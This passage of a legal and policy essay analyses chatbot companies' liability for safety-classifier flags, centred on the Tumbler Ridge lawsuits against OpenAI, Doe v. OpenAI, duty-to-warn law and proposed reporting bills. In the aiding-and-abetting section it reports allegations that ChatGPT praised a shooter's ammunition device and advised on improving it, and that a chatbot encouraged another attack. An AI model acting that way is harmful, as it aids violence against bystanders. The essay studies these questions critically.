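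| Negligent entrustment (giving something dangerous to an unfit person) | That this person was unfit, or it should have known | Considerably |
| Strict liability for failing to warn | A risk of the product that experts knew or could have known | Slightly, because one flag concerns a user and not the product |
| Aiding and abetting | The specific wrong, with actual knowledge | Very little |
| Punitive damages | An officer, director or managing agent consciously disregarded the danger, or approved of an employee doing so | Very little |

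The category of the flag also matters. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that Judge Seeborg said failure to warn depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The flag on the Tuesday message would therefore be weak evidence that the company knew its sender might attack a classmate.

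### Can a company know what only its software recorded?

Courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as the company's knowledge, but they treat a computer program as a tool that has no knowledge of its own.

*Intel v. Sulyma* (2020) suggests how a court might regard an unread flag. An Intel employee often visited a website that held documents about his retirement investments, but he testified that he did not remember seeing them. His deadline for suing depended on when he gained "actual knowledge" of the facts in those documents. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he had to be aware of the facts, and that having access to the documents was not enough.

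A chatbot company can make the same argument about a log entry. The family's best answer is that the company, unlike Sulyma, built software to do the reading for it. Companies run classifiers to find dangerous messages, and they sometimes act on the results before a person reviews them. If a company's software closes an account and emails the user that "we have identified" a violation, the company will struggle to argue later that it had not identified one.

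Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after two trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. One side said the other must have known the price was a mistake. Since no person had been involved in the trades, the court looked at what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the software. For a safety classifier, that approach would establish only general knowledge, because its engineers know that some flags will be real but know nothing about individual future users.

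A company can still be almost certain that some of its unread flags are right. In the invented table, 8 of 58 flags were right. If a company left another 58 flags of the same quality unread, and each had the same independent chance of being right, the chance that all of them were false would be about 1 in 5,000. The company could be almost certain that it was ignoring people in danger without knowing who they were. This is good evidence of negligence, but it does not show that the company knew any one person's plans.

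Once a reviewer reads the conversation, the company knows what the user wrote, though it may still misjudge what the words mean. Human review therefore makes it easier for a plaintiff to prove knowledge, but it also helps the company prove that it took reasonable care. How much it helps the company depends on the reviewer's training, how long they spent on each flag, how much of the conversation they read and whether they recorded their reasons.

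### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack wounded 27 other people, according to the B.C. government (2026).

OpenAI's software had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. The category was "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the account then went to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police.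 OpenAI banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", so it did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public.

Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also said it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities at the time. OpenAI can therefore hardly deny that employees knew about at least some of the messages. The main dispute is whether employees learned from those messages that she was likely to hurt someone.

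The stored record may also have given OpenAI a second chance to refer the account. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer it under its revised criteria, which it began developing "several months ago". If OpenAI adopted those criteria before the shooting, the families can ask why nobody applied them to accounts it had already banned. In March 2026, Solomon told OpenAI to do a similar check on every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

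### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI on March 9, alleging that the company knew Van Rootselaar was planning a mass attack (The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026). Seven families filed suits in federal court in San Francisco on April 29. That spring Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

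On September 2, another 30 people who had been at the school sued, including students, teachers and a principal. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these new suits because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

British Columbia and the local school board filed their own suit on September 21. They want OpenAI to pay public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school, but they gave no total (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Their eight claims include failing to warn the police, negligent entrustment, and aiding and abetting a mass shooting. The province sued tobacco and opioid companies under special statutes, but here it relies on California's ordinary case law. By mid-November there were 41 suits.

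### Who decided not to call the police?

The plaintiffs allege that two reviewers considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the September complaints add that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled the safety team. Chris Lehane runs the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy. One complaint alleges, only "on information and belief", that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it.

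Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. He said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part in the decision. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon did not deny that some reviewers had recommended a referral.

This dispute hardly affects whether OpenAI knew about the messages, because the reviewers' knowledge counts as the company's regardless of who made the final decision. It matters more for punitive damages, since Altman is plainly an officer of the company. Jurors would also probably forgive a mistaken judgement by threat specialists more readily than a decision to protect the company's image.

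The families should ask how many accounts the same team recommended for referral that year. If there were ten, rejecting one recommendation would look reckless. If there were 5,000 and almost all of those users turned out to be harmless, the rejection would look much more ordinary. Jurors know how Van Rootselaar's case ended, so without this figure they could easily overestimate how clear the danger was in June 2025.

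### OpenAI's defences

In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia because the shooting raised questions about the province's policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California, which is a good answer on the question of what OpenAI knew.

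OpenAI also argued that it would be easier to compel evidence in British Columbia. But in October it went to court there to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents related to the shooting (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, because a regulator's powers differ from a civil court's, but the plaintiffs will surely mention the challenge.

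On November 18, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits on other grounds. It argued that it had no duty to warn anyone and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot just as it protects books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

If the judge accepted the comparison with books, whether OpenAI knew could matter even more. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court ruled that a city could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book if he did not know what was in it. But OpenAI differs from a bookseller because its own product writes the replies. The First Amendment also seems a weak defence to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim concerns what employees failed to do after reading the messages.

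On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the public release of most of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT on December 8, excluding those about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs will show what reviewers could have read in June 2025, but only OpenAI's internal records can establish what they opened. As of December 5, Corley does not appear to have ruled on the motions to dismiss.

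### *Doe v. OpenAI*

In another case, OpenAI reopened an account a day after closing it. Edelson PC filed the complaint in April 2026 for a woman using the name Jane Doe. Her former boyfriend believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea. He used ChatGPT to write fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family and colleagues.

On August 28, 2025, OpenAI told him it had closed his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI replied the same day that it had carefully reviewed the account and would uphold the ban. The next day it apologised for its mistake and restored his access.

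The complaint says that a human member of the safety team made the second decision after seeing alarming material in the account. That may be right, but the emails it quotes do not identify any reviewer. Doe did not have the chat logs when she sued, and she knew about the ban only because the man had copied her on his emails.

The lawyers also say that the reviewed account contained a conversation called "Violence list expansion". They know this title from a screenshot he sent around September 25, almost four weeks after the review, so the conversation may not have existed when OpenAI restored the account.

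The original flag could have been a false positive. The man later sent OpenAI a list of his files, including one about "400 million" suffocations in the womb every night. A classifier might mistake that sort of writing for a discussion of chemical weapons. The lawyers argue that his arrest in January 2026, on charges of making bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, showed that the flag was correct. The arrest is evidence that he was dangerous, but not that he had used ChatGPT to plan a mass-casualty attack.

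Doe's email to OpenAI on November 13, 2025 is much better proof of notice. She named the man, called him her stalker and explained how he was using ChatGPT against her. The next day she received a reply from OpenAI's support address calling her report "extremely serious and troubling". Yet *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the company later said it had suspended the account on April 8, 2026, when it first learned of the situation. A court could date OpenAI's knowledge to November if a person read her email then. If software wrote the reply, the company could again argue that no employee was aware, although a jury might find it unreasonable to leave such an email unread.

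Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI on April 13 to keep the account closed until a hearing in May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17. The emergency order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

Negligent entrustment seems to fit Doe's case better than Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI deliberately gave the man his account back after a ban, while Van Rootselaar got around her ban by opening another account.

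### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, allegedly after asking ChatGPT for advice. A woman has sued in federal court, alleging that the chatbot encouraged the attack. According to Law360, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plan and that it had no duty to warn.

"Could not have known" is a stronger claim than "did not know", because it denies constructive knowledge as well as actual knowledge. If a classifier flagged his conversations, the stronger claim would be hard to defend, even if nobody opened the flag. Press accounts do not mention a flag. If there was none, the plaintiff could argue that a reasonable detector would have caught him. She would then need evidence about how often such detectors catch similar conversations and how many harmless users they flag.

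Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting. Crimes usually require a more culpable state of mind than ordinary negligence, so an unread flag would probably matter less there than in the civil suit.

### Does knowing create a duty to warn?

A person who knows about a danger does not always have to warn anyone. American law generally imposes no duty to protect people from a third party's violence unless the defendant has a special relationship with the attacker or the victim.

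The plaintiffs rely on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. About two months later, Poddar killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned. The Supreme Court of California ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they realise, or by professional standards should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence.

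Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. McIntyre reports OpenAI's reply that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The alleged overruling of OpenAI's safety staff resembles the superior's order in *Tarasoff*. But the psychologist had met his patient in person and diagnosed him, while OpenAI's reviewers saw only text from one of hundreds of millions of users.

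Since 1985, a California statute has limited even a real psychotherapist's liability to cases where a patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the state's highest court also found no duty to warn the police or local parents about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood and did so after his release. The Tumbler Ridge families would have a much stronger case if the chat logs turned out to identify the school.

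The families can also try to avoid *Tarasoff* by arguing that ChatGPT made the attack more likely. A defendant who helps create a danger normally owes a duty of care even without a special relationship. The Canadian Press reports that Corley described ChatGPT's responses to Van Rootselaar, including its alleged replies to requests for violent fantasies, as a central issue in the cases. With this argument, the families would rely less on the flag and more on what ChatGPT wrote.

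### Aiding and abetting

The claim that OpenAI aided the shooting must overcome *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal anti-terrorism law, saying that the companies knew the group used their services and did too little to remove it. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected their claim. The companies had provided the same service to everyone, and nobody alleged that they knew about the planned attack. Aiding and abetting requires conscious participation, and failing to stop a known group of bad users did not meet that standard.

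*Taamneh* interpreted a federal statute, so it does not control claims under California law, but it drew on general principles that California courts may well follow. The Tumbler Ridge families have some stronger facts than the *Taamneh* plaintiffs did, because OpenAI had identified one particular user and ChatGPT wrote individual replies to her. According to the magazine Mother Jones, ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had made "super cute" and later advised her on improving it.

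OpenAI's knowledge and its alleged help may concern different accounts, which is a problem for the families' aiding and abetting claim. Reviewers knew about the first account, and OpenAI closed it. Any help in the months before the shooting would have come through the second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about. The families can argue that OpenAI's system for catching banned users should have detected the second account. That would support a negligence claim, but aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge.

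### Would a warning have prevented the shooting?

In a California negligence case, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, as Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. Conduct usually fails that test if the same harm would have happened without it.

A warning to the police can prevent an attack only if officers act on it and their action works. Suppose jurors think there is a 60% chance that officers would have taken a report about Van Rootselaar seriously in June 2025, and a 50% chance that, if they had, their intervention would have prevented the attack eight months later. The chance that a warning would have prevented the attack is then 30%, which is too low for the families to prove causation on this claim, even if OpenAI knew exactly how dangerous she was. On this question, police records of how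 officers handled similar reports would help both sides more than anything in OpenAI's logs.

### Matching known images of child abuse

In cases about images of child sexual abuse, American courts have also considered what a company knows from an automated result. Email providers compute a short code, called a hash, from each attachment and compare it with the hashes of known abuse images. Federal law requires a provider to report these images once it has actual knowledge of them, but does not require it to look for them.

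Police can usually repeat a search that a private company has already carried out, but they need a warrant to go further. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether officers may open a file when software has matched it and no employee has looked:

- In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit allowed it. The match made the contents virtually certain, so a detective who opened the files learned nothing important that Google's search had not already established.
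- In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit did not. Google's report gave only a general category for four attachments, and the officer learned much more by looking at them.
- In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that a match alone did not justify opening the file without a warrant. It still allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

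These cases concern police powers, not a company's liability. But if courts disagree about whether an almost certain match is equivalent to a person viewing the content, a company has a strong argument that a classifier flag doesn't show it knew about content that nobody opened.

An exact match is far more reliable than a classifier's flag. With a common type of 256-bit hash, the chance that two different files share a code is about 1 in 10 to the power of 77. Companies also use looser hashes that recognise resized copies and make slightly more mistakes. Suppose one file in a million is a known abuse image, and the system catches them all but wrongly matches one harmless file in a billion. About 999 of every 1,000 matches would be right. The earlier hypothetical detector, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would be right about once in 11,000 flags at the same base rate.

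A match also relies on a person's earlier decision that the same image was illegal. That decision may have been wrong, but the matching software does not have to interpret anything, whereas a classifier has to assess material that nobody has judged before. In 2022, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described a father whose Google account was closed after he photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. Google's classifier had flagged the photo, which was a new image, and a human reviewer at Google had also looked at the case. The police cleared him, so human review does not always correct a classifier's mistake.

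### Does liability reward companies for not looking?

If flags lead to lawsuits, a company might decide to flag fewer conversations. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on a record that OpenAI's detector created, and a rival that never scanned its users' conversations would have had no such record.

The best-known example of this problem is *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). An anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. A New York judge ruled that Prodigy could be liable for the post as its publisher, partly because Prodigy screened messages for offensive language and presented itself as a family service. In 1991, a federal judge had treated Prodigy's competitor CompuServe more leniently because CompuServe did not review what people posted.

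Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's content and from liability for removing it in good faith. A year later, in *Zeran v. America Online*, a federal appeals court ruled that a service keeps this protection even after someone complains about a post. The court reasoned in part that liability based on notice would discourage services from checking content. Courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers replies that a chatbot writes, but the concern about discouraging checks applies either way.

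Negligence law reduces this incentive because a company can be liable for what it should have known. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after their crews missed weather reports they could have heard on a working radio. Most tugs did not have reliable radios, but the court held the owners liable because reasonable care required having one. A family could similarly argue that a large chatbot company must have a detector, even if its competitors do not.

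Companies have a stronger incentive not to build a detector when a claim requires actual knowledge. Wilful blindness would cover a manager who told staff not to open the highest-scoring flags to avoid having to act on them. It probably would not cover a company that never built a detector, because the company might not believe that any particular user was dangerous.

The rules on child-abuse images require companies to report images they know about but not to search for them. Reporting figures show that such a duty need not stop large companies from looking. In 2023, Facebook sent almost 18 million reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and Google sent about 1.5 million. Apple sent 267, after abandoning a plan to scan photographs that users uploaded to its cloud service. The gap does not show that Apple was trying to avoid liability, since it gave privacy and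 security as its reasons and the companies' services differ.

Liability could also push companies to report too many people. A company that sent the police every flag from the hypothetical detector would be wrong about nearly nine in ten of the people it reported. It would report thousands of harmless people to protect itself, and the police might start to ignore its reports.

A better rule would make a company liable for handling its flags unreasonably, not for having them. Whether the handling was reasonable would depend on the cost of review and how often the flags are right. If a review costs $5 and one flag in seven is right, the company spends about $35 per real case it finds, and leaving such flags unread would be hard to excuse. If only one flag in 10,000 is right, the cost rises to $50,000 per real case, and the company could reasonably review only the highest scores or improve the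 detector first.

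## Who should set the threshold, and does staying below it excuse the company?

A company can review everything its classifier flags and still be at fault if it set the threshold wrongly. The threshold determines how many harmless people the company will disturb to reach one more person in danger.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a calibrated score gives a probability *p* that a case is real. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Acting on the case has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because the alarm may be false. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

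*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/100, or 0.01. The right threshold also depends on the response, because some false alarms do much more damage than others. These ratios are invented:

| Response | How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Show the user a crisis line number | 999 | 0.1% |
| Have a reviewer read the conversation | 99 | 1% |
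| Send the police to the user's home | 9 | 10% |

The Tuesday message had about a 7% chance of being real, so under these ratios the company should show the number and have someone read the conversation, but not call the police. Statisticians can estimate how many errors of each kind a threshold will produce, but choosing a ratio means deciding how many frightened families are as bad as one death, which is a value judgement.

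An engineer could not apply a 1% threshold by setting the cut-off at a score of 0.01, because the hypothetical classifier's scores are not probabilities. The formula also assumes that acting always prevents the harm. If acting prevents it only one time in ten, a miss counts a tenth as much in the calculation, and the 1% threshold rises to about 9%.

Staffing can also set the threshold. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. The invented classifier flags 58 of every 1,000 messages at a threshold of 0.5, and 15 at 0.8. A company whose staff can read only 15 of every 1,000 has in effect chosen 0.8, and it will miss half the real cases even if its official threshold is 0.5.

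### The same sum in negligence law

American judges have used a similar calculation since *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew adjusted its mooring lines, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and could have raised the alarm in time to save the barge if he had been aboard. Hand ruled that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

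For a classifier, the burden is the expected harm and expense from false alarms, and the probability times the loss is the expected harm and expense from misses. A court judging a threshold should look at the extra flags that a lower one would produce. Lowering the invented classifier's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 43 flags, of which 3 are correct. If each review costs $5, the company pays $215, or about $72 for each extra person it correctly flags, an expense that would be hard to justify refusing. If every flag led to a police visit, the same change would send officers to 40 more harmless people.

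In California, the judge asks jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done, but doesn't give them Hand's formula. They have to judge by instinct how the expense of reviewers compares with the harm from both kinds of error. They may well judge this differently from the company, which pays for the reviewers while other people suffer most of the harm.

### OpenAI's detector and its rule for calling the police

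OpenAI uses a numeric threshold to decide which conversations its software flags, and a written criterion to decide which cases its staff report. The software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, but staff did not report it because they judged that it did not meet the written criterion. A lower numeric threshold would not have changed that decision.

O'Leary told Canada's AI minister on February 26, 2026 that OpenAI had since made its old criterion, "credible and imminent planning", more flexible. Her reason was that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account. She promised that the company would periodically assess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence, but she gave no figures for those thresholds and did not promise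 to lower them.

The new criterion is looser about evidence, but the risk must still be "imminent and credible", as OpenAI put it in April. The shooting took place eight months after the flag, so "imminent" may still be a problem in similar cases. The phrase also doesn't specify a probability, so one reviewer might call a 5% chance of violence credible and another might require 50%.

OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI gave no baseline, so the figure doesn't show whether the new criteria had increased referrals. It also doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous.

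### Can the families use the change against OpenAI?

If someone takes a measure after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the injured person from using that measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. The rule exists mainly because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix a danger. It applies to the Tumbler Ridge suits because they are in federal court.

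Rule 407 excludes evidence only of measures that a company takes after the injury. OpenAI began revising its criteria several months before O'Leary's letter, which she sent 16 days after the shooting. If OpenAI adopted the flexible criteria before the February 10 shooting, the rule doesn't exclude them, and the families can use them to argue that the company already knew of better criteria. If it adopted them afterwards, the families would need to offer the evidence for another purpose that the rule allows, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. If an OpenAI witness testified that no workable criterion could have caught the account, the court would probably admit the letter.

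The sentence about referring the account today is harder to classify. Federal courts often exclude evidence of a repair but not of an investigation into what went wrong. The families could argue that the sentence is a finding about the old decision. OpenAI could answer that it only describes what the new criteria do, so admitting it as evidence would reveal the repair.

Even if a jury sees the sentence, it is weaker evidence than it looks, because by the time O'Leary wrote it, everyone at OpenAI knew what the account's owner had done. In a fairer test, reviewers who had never heard of the case would apply the new criteria to that account and to a few hundred others that OpenAI banned in the same period. If they referred it and only a handful of the others, that would be strong evidence that a better criterion was practical.

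A different rule applies to the suicide cases coordinated in California's state courts. Section 1151 of the state's Evidence Code bars evidence of later repairs as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a passenger whose vehicle had gone off a road into a canyon blamed its aluminium gearbox. The manufacturer later switched to malleable iron. California's highest court let the jury hear about the switch, because a strict liability claim concerns a defective product and does not require culpable conduct. The court also doubted that a mass producer would leave a defect unrepaired, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of the repair out of one trial.

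If OpenAI lowered its self-harm threshold after Adam Raine's death, his parents could use the change to argue that the earlier product was defective, provided the court treats ChatGPT as a product. They could not use it to argue that OpenAI was careless. The judge would have to tell jurors to consider the change for one claim and ignore it for the other, which jurors would find hard.

### Letting each company choose

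Each AI company currently sets its own policy on when to inform the police, as the cybersecurity law scholar Emily Laidlaw told The Canadian Press (2026). She said Canada could require reports by law, but that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable".

Companies are in some ways well placed to set the threshold, because they can measure their own classifiers' errors and adjust it within hours when users' language changes, whereas a legislature might take years. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the Canadian law professor Robert Diab favours voluntary standards that companies work out with the police and health professionals. He argues that AI companies see only fragments of language and lack information about a user's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, which a proper threat assessment needs. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police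 already knew about the shooter's mental-health crises and had once seized guns from her home.

His example also supports the opposite conclusion. A referral would have combined the context the police had with the conversations OpenAI had. A company's lack of context is a good reason not to judge the danger alone, but a weaker reason not to tell the police.

American law gives companies wide discretion over when to call the police about a user, but the Stored Communications Act, if it covers chatbots, limits how low they can set their threshold. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the Act generally forbids communication providers to give customers' data to the government unless they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI (2026) uses similar wording in its policy on government requests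 for data. A company that reported everyone with a 1% chance of violence might find it hard to claim such a belief each time, even if the cost formula favoured reporting them.

A company also can't defend its threshold simply by showing that its competitors use the same one, because an entire industry may be slow to adopt a cheap safeguard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which concerned tugs without working radios, Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Common practice is still useful evidence because it shows what others found practical, but AI companies have no shared threshold to point to.

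### A legal duty to report

Van Dort proposes a duty modelled on the American law that requires providers to report images of child sexual abuse they know about. Under her proposal, providers would send a tipline the content that their algorithms flag as a serious threat, and a body of experts would decide what to pass to the police. Providers would no longer have to make the hardest decisions, and trained people would screen out many false alarms. Diab considers a similar agency, modelled on the Canadian centre that screens banks' reports of suspicious transactions. He objects that it would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations.

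The number of flags is an even bigger problem. Suppose one user in 100,000 poses a real threat in a given week, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among 100 million users, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct, and if each expert could assess 500 flags a week, the tipline would need about 2,000 experts. The panel could do its job only if companies first reviewed the flags themselves or raised their thresholds sharply, so companies would still make the most important decision, which is which flags reach the panel.

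Police visits can also do harm. OpenAI had worried that "over-enforcement" could hurt young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. The Centre thinks mandatory reporting is in tension with the privacy protections in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Diab adds that people who fear a police report may stop discussing difficult emotions with a chatbot. In the United States, if a law forced companies to search conversations, courts might treat the search as the government's own and require a warrant. The child-abuse law avoids this by not requiring providers to search.

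Pressure for some kind of duty is nonetheless growing. On December 3, 2026, 21 American prosecutors urged AI companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They complained that OpenAI had no mandatory policy of alerting police when users indicate a plan to harm others.

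### The bills of 2026

Canada's government introduced its Safe Social Media Act, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), on June 10, 2026. Section 51 would require a chatbot to act when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to harm themselves, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person.

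The section sets no score or error rate, though a company would need some kind of classifier to comply. An interruption does much less damage than a police visit, so the cost formula supports a low threshold for interrupting. The bill also includes a due diligence defence, which in Canadian regulatory law generally protects a company that took all reasonable care. A company that missed a suicidal message could argue that its threshold was reasonable, and the dispute would again be about how the harm of a missed message compares with the harm of a needless interruption.

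The bill would make companies disclose how many threat reports they make to the police and the criteria, "if any", they use for them, but it would not require them to report threats. British Columbia had asked for a duty to report, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, criticised the omission in Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The bill is closer to what the Canadian law professor Michael Geist proposed in March in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He wanted companies to disclose their standards first, so that the government could develop uniform ones if those proved too strict. Opponents think even disclosure will push companies to report too much, as The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues.

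By December 5, the committee studying the bill had one day of public testimony left and expected to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so a reporting duty is unlikely to enter the bill without its support.

California's AB 1988 would base a chatbot's duties on the number of flagged statements. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the version of April 14, 2026, which applies to "credible crisis expressions". The California Legislature's analysis defines these as statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others. After the first one, the chatbot would have to display a warning and refer the user to a crisis line. After a second within 72 hours, it would have to stop responding until a human moderator had read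 the expression in context and documented what to do.

This rule guarantees a human review without involving the police, but its effect would depend on the classifier's error rate. Suppose a user sends 20 harmless messages in 72 hours. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the user has a 26% chance of triggering the pause. If it wrongly flags 1%, the chance is less than 2%. So under a statute that counts flags, whoever tunes the classifier largely determines how often the pause is triggered.

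The federal CHATBOT Act, a bipartisan bill from four senators, relies more on parents. Its provisions include family accounts, tools for monitoring a child's chatbot use and parental consent before a minor can open an account (Senate Commerce Committee, *CHATBOT Act*, 2026).

### A regulator could set an error rate

A regulator would do better to specify how well a classifier must perform than to set a score threshold. A score of 0.5 means different things on different classifiers, and a company could satisfy a rule based on that number by rescaling its scores. Legal alcohol limits avoid this problem because all accurate machines measure the same concentration. For a classifier, the regulator could require, for example, that it catch at least 80% of real cases in an independent test while flagging no more than 1% of harmless users.

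The regulator would also have to define what counts as a real case, and that choice affects how well a classifier works. Ding and colleagues tested moderation models under strict, moderate and loose definitions of harm. Performance varied a great deal, even though they adjusted the open models' cut-offs for each definition. Qwen3Guard, for example, did best on users' prompts under the strict definition, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 19.2% under the loose one. A company that changes its policy therefore needs to test its classifier again, because moving the cut-off may not be enough.

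A public body has a better claim than a company to decide how many wrongful police visits are worth one prevented attack, since it can consult the people who would bear both risks. But it may be slow, and it will hear mostly from large companies and victims' families. People whom the police might wrongly visit don't know in advance that it will happen to them, so they are unlikely to attend the hearings. A regulator should probably set the acceptable error rates for serious responses, such as police reports, and each company should find the threshold that achieves them on its own classifier.

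### A jury decides afterwards

Without such rules, a jury may end up judging the threshold. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), Anat Lior argues that a duty on AI firms to protect or warn could make their liability clearer. According to VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, most American states already recognise some version of the therapist's duty from *Tarasoff*. A jury can examine the actual conversation, which no legislature could foresee, and can make a company pay for harm that its own calculation left out.

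Jurors know the outcome when they judge whether a precaution was needed. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, about a quarter of the people who judged a flood precaution in advance thought a city should pay for it. Among those who learned that a flood had followed, more than half thought the city had been negligent not to take it.

Jurors also see an unrepresentative set of cases. They meet the family of the person the detector missed, but not the 40 harmless people the police would have visited if the threshold had been lower. If companies lost every such case, they would keep lowering their thresholds. Lawsuits by people who were wrongly reported would do little to counter this pressure, because federal law permits disclosures that companies make in good faith.

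A judge could reduce this problem by letting the company show how a lower threshold would have affected everyone else. Jurors would then judge what the company chose, which was a policy that affected many people. The company should have to produce records from before the harm, since it could easily select favorable figures when preparing for trial.

### Does following the rules excuse the company?

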